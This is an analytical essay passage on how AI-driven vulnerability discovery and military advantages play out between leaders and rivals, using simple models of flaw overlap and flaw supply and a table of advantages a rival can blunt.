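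A defender gains more by searching first when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a defender finds and fixes 100 flaws, and an attacker searching separately finds 80. If 40 appear on both lists, the attacker loses half of what it found. If the two searches were independent, the defender probably also found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 200. If only 4 appear on both lists, the attacker keeps 76 of its 80, and the same reasoning gives a total of about 2,000. Real searches aren't independent, because both sides will find the easy flaws first, so this method tends to underestimate the total.

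Two pieces of evidence suggest a substantial overlap between the flaws that AI finds and those that others find. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to other computers, told users that they had "seen a number of cases" in which another researcher independently discovered a flaw that AI had already found. In Anthropic's ledger, about 1,670 (23 per cent) of the 7,349 entries with public details were duplicates. These entries may be unrepresentative, because Anthropic has less reason to hide a flaw that somebody else has reported. Still, if rivals' models tend to find the same flaws, each patch removes one that an attacker would probably have used.

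Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they introduce n new ones a month and defenders remove a share r of those present, the number settles where additions and removals are equal, at

n/r.

If 100 new flaws appear each month and defenders remove 10 per cent of all existing flaws each month, the total settles at 1,000. If they remove 50 per cent, it settles at 200. Better tools can therefore greatly reduce the supply of flaws without ending it. Using them to check code before release, as many Glasswing partners now do, could reduce it further. AI can also make the problem worse. The Hacker News cites tests by two security companies in which AI-written patches introduced new risks.

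### Which AI advantages a rival can blunt

The advantages in this table run roughly from the most exposed to countermeasures to the least.

| AI advantage | What a rival can change | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A particular exploit | Fix the flaw or replace the software | The ability to look for another |
| Predicting an opponent's decisions | Choose at random, hide information or supply false data | Forecasts of things the opponent doesn't decide, such as the weather |
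| Finding and targeting forces | Move them, hide them or add decoys | Better sensors and analysis for the next search |
| Finding software flaws in general | Search its own software first, or isolate important systems | The model, though with fewer flaws to find |
| Faster weapons design | Develop a counter to each new weapon | The ability to design the next one |
| Higher productivity | Very little about its own practices would help | Almost all of it |

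An advantage in forecasting can be as fragile as an exploit. If a model predicts a general's moves from his habits, he can change those habits or choose his moves at random. He can't as easily hide how many shells his country's factories can make, so a forecast of when he will run out is harder to spoil.

A leader that develops weapons fast enough can turn a series of temporary advantages into a lasting one. Suppose each new weapon works for two years before the rival finds a counter. A leader that produces a weapon every four years has an advantage half the time. If AI speeds up design so that a new weapon arrives every two years, the leader always has one that works. But the leader must also build factories, make the weapons and train people to use them, so faster design may not shorten the whole process much. Fearon suggests that the most important military effects may come from using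 AGI to make the defence industry more efficient.

A rival can do little to counter the leader's higher productivity, but nuclear weapons can still protect it from invasion, however rich the leader becomes. The leader may also lose some of the benefit through its own mistakes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries slower to reach advanced AI could pull ahead later if they manage its accidents and misuse better. In an invented example, the leader gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to such problems, while the follower starts two years later, gains 80 and loses 10. The follower nets 70 a year to the leader's 60, and its total catches up 14 years after the leader started. The leader would have those 14 years to spend its extra wealth on research, weapons or better safeguards.
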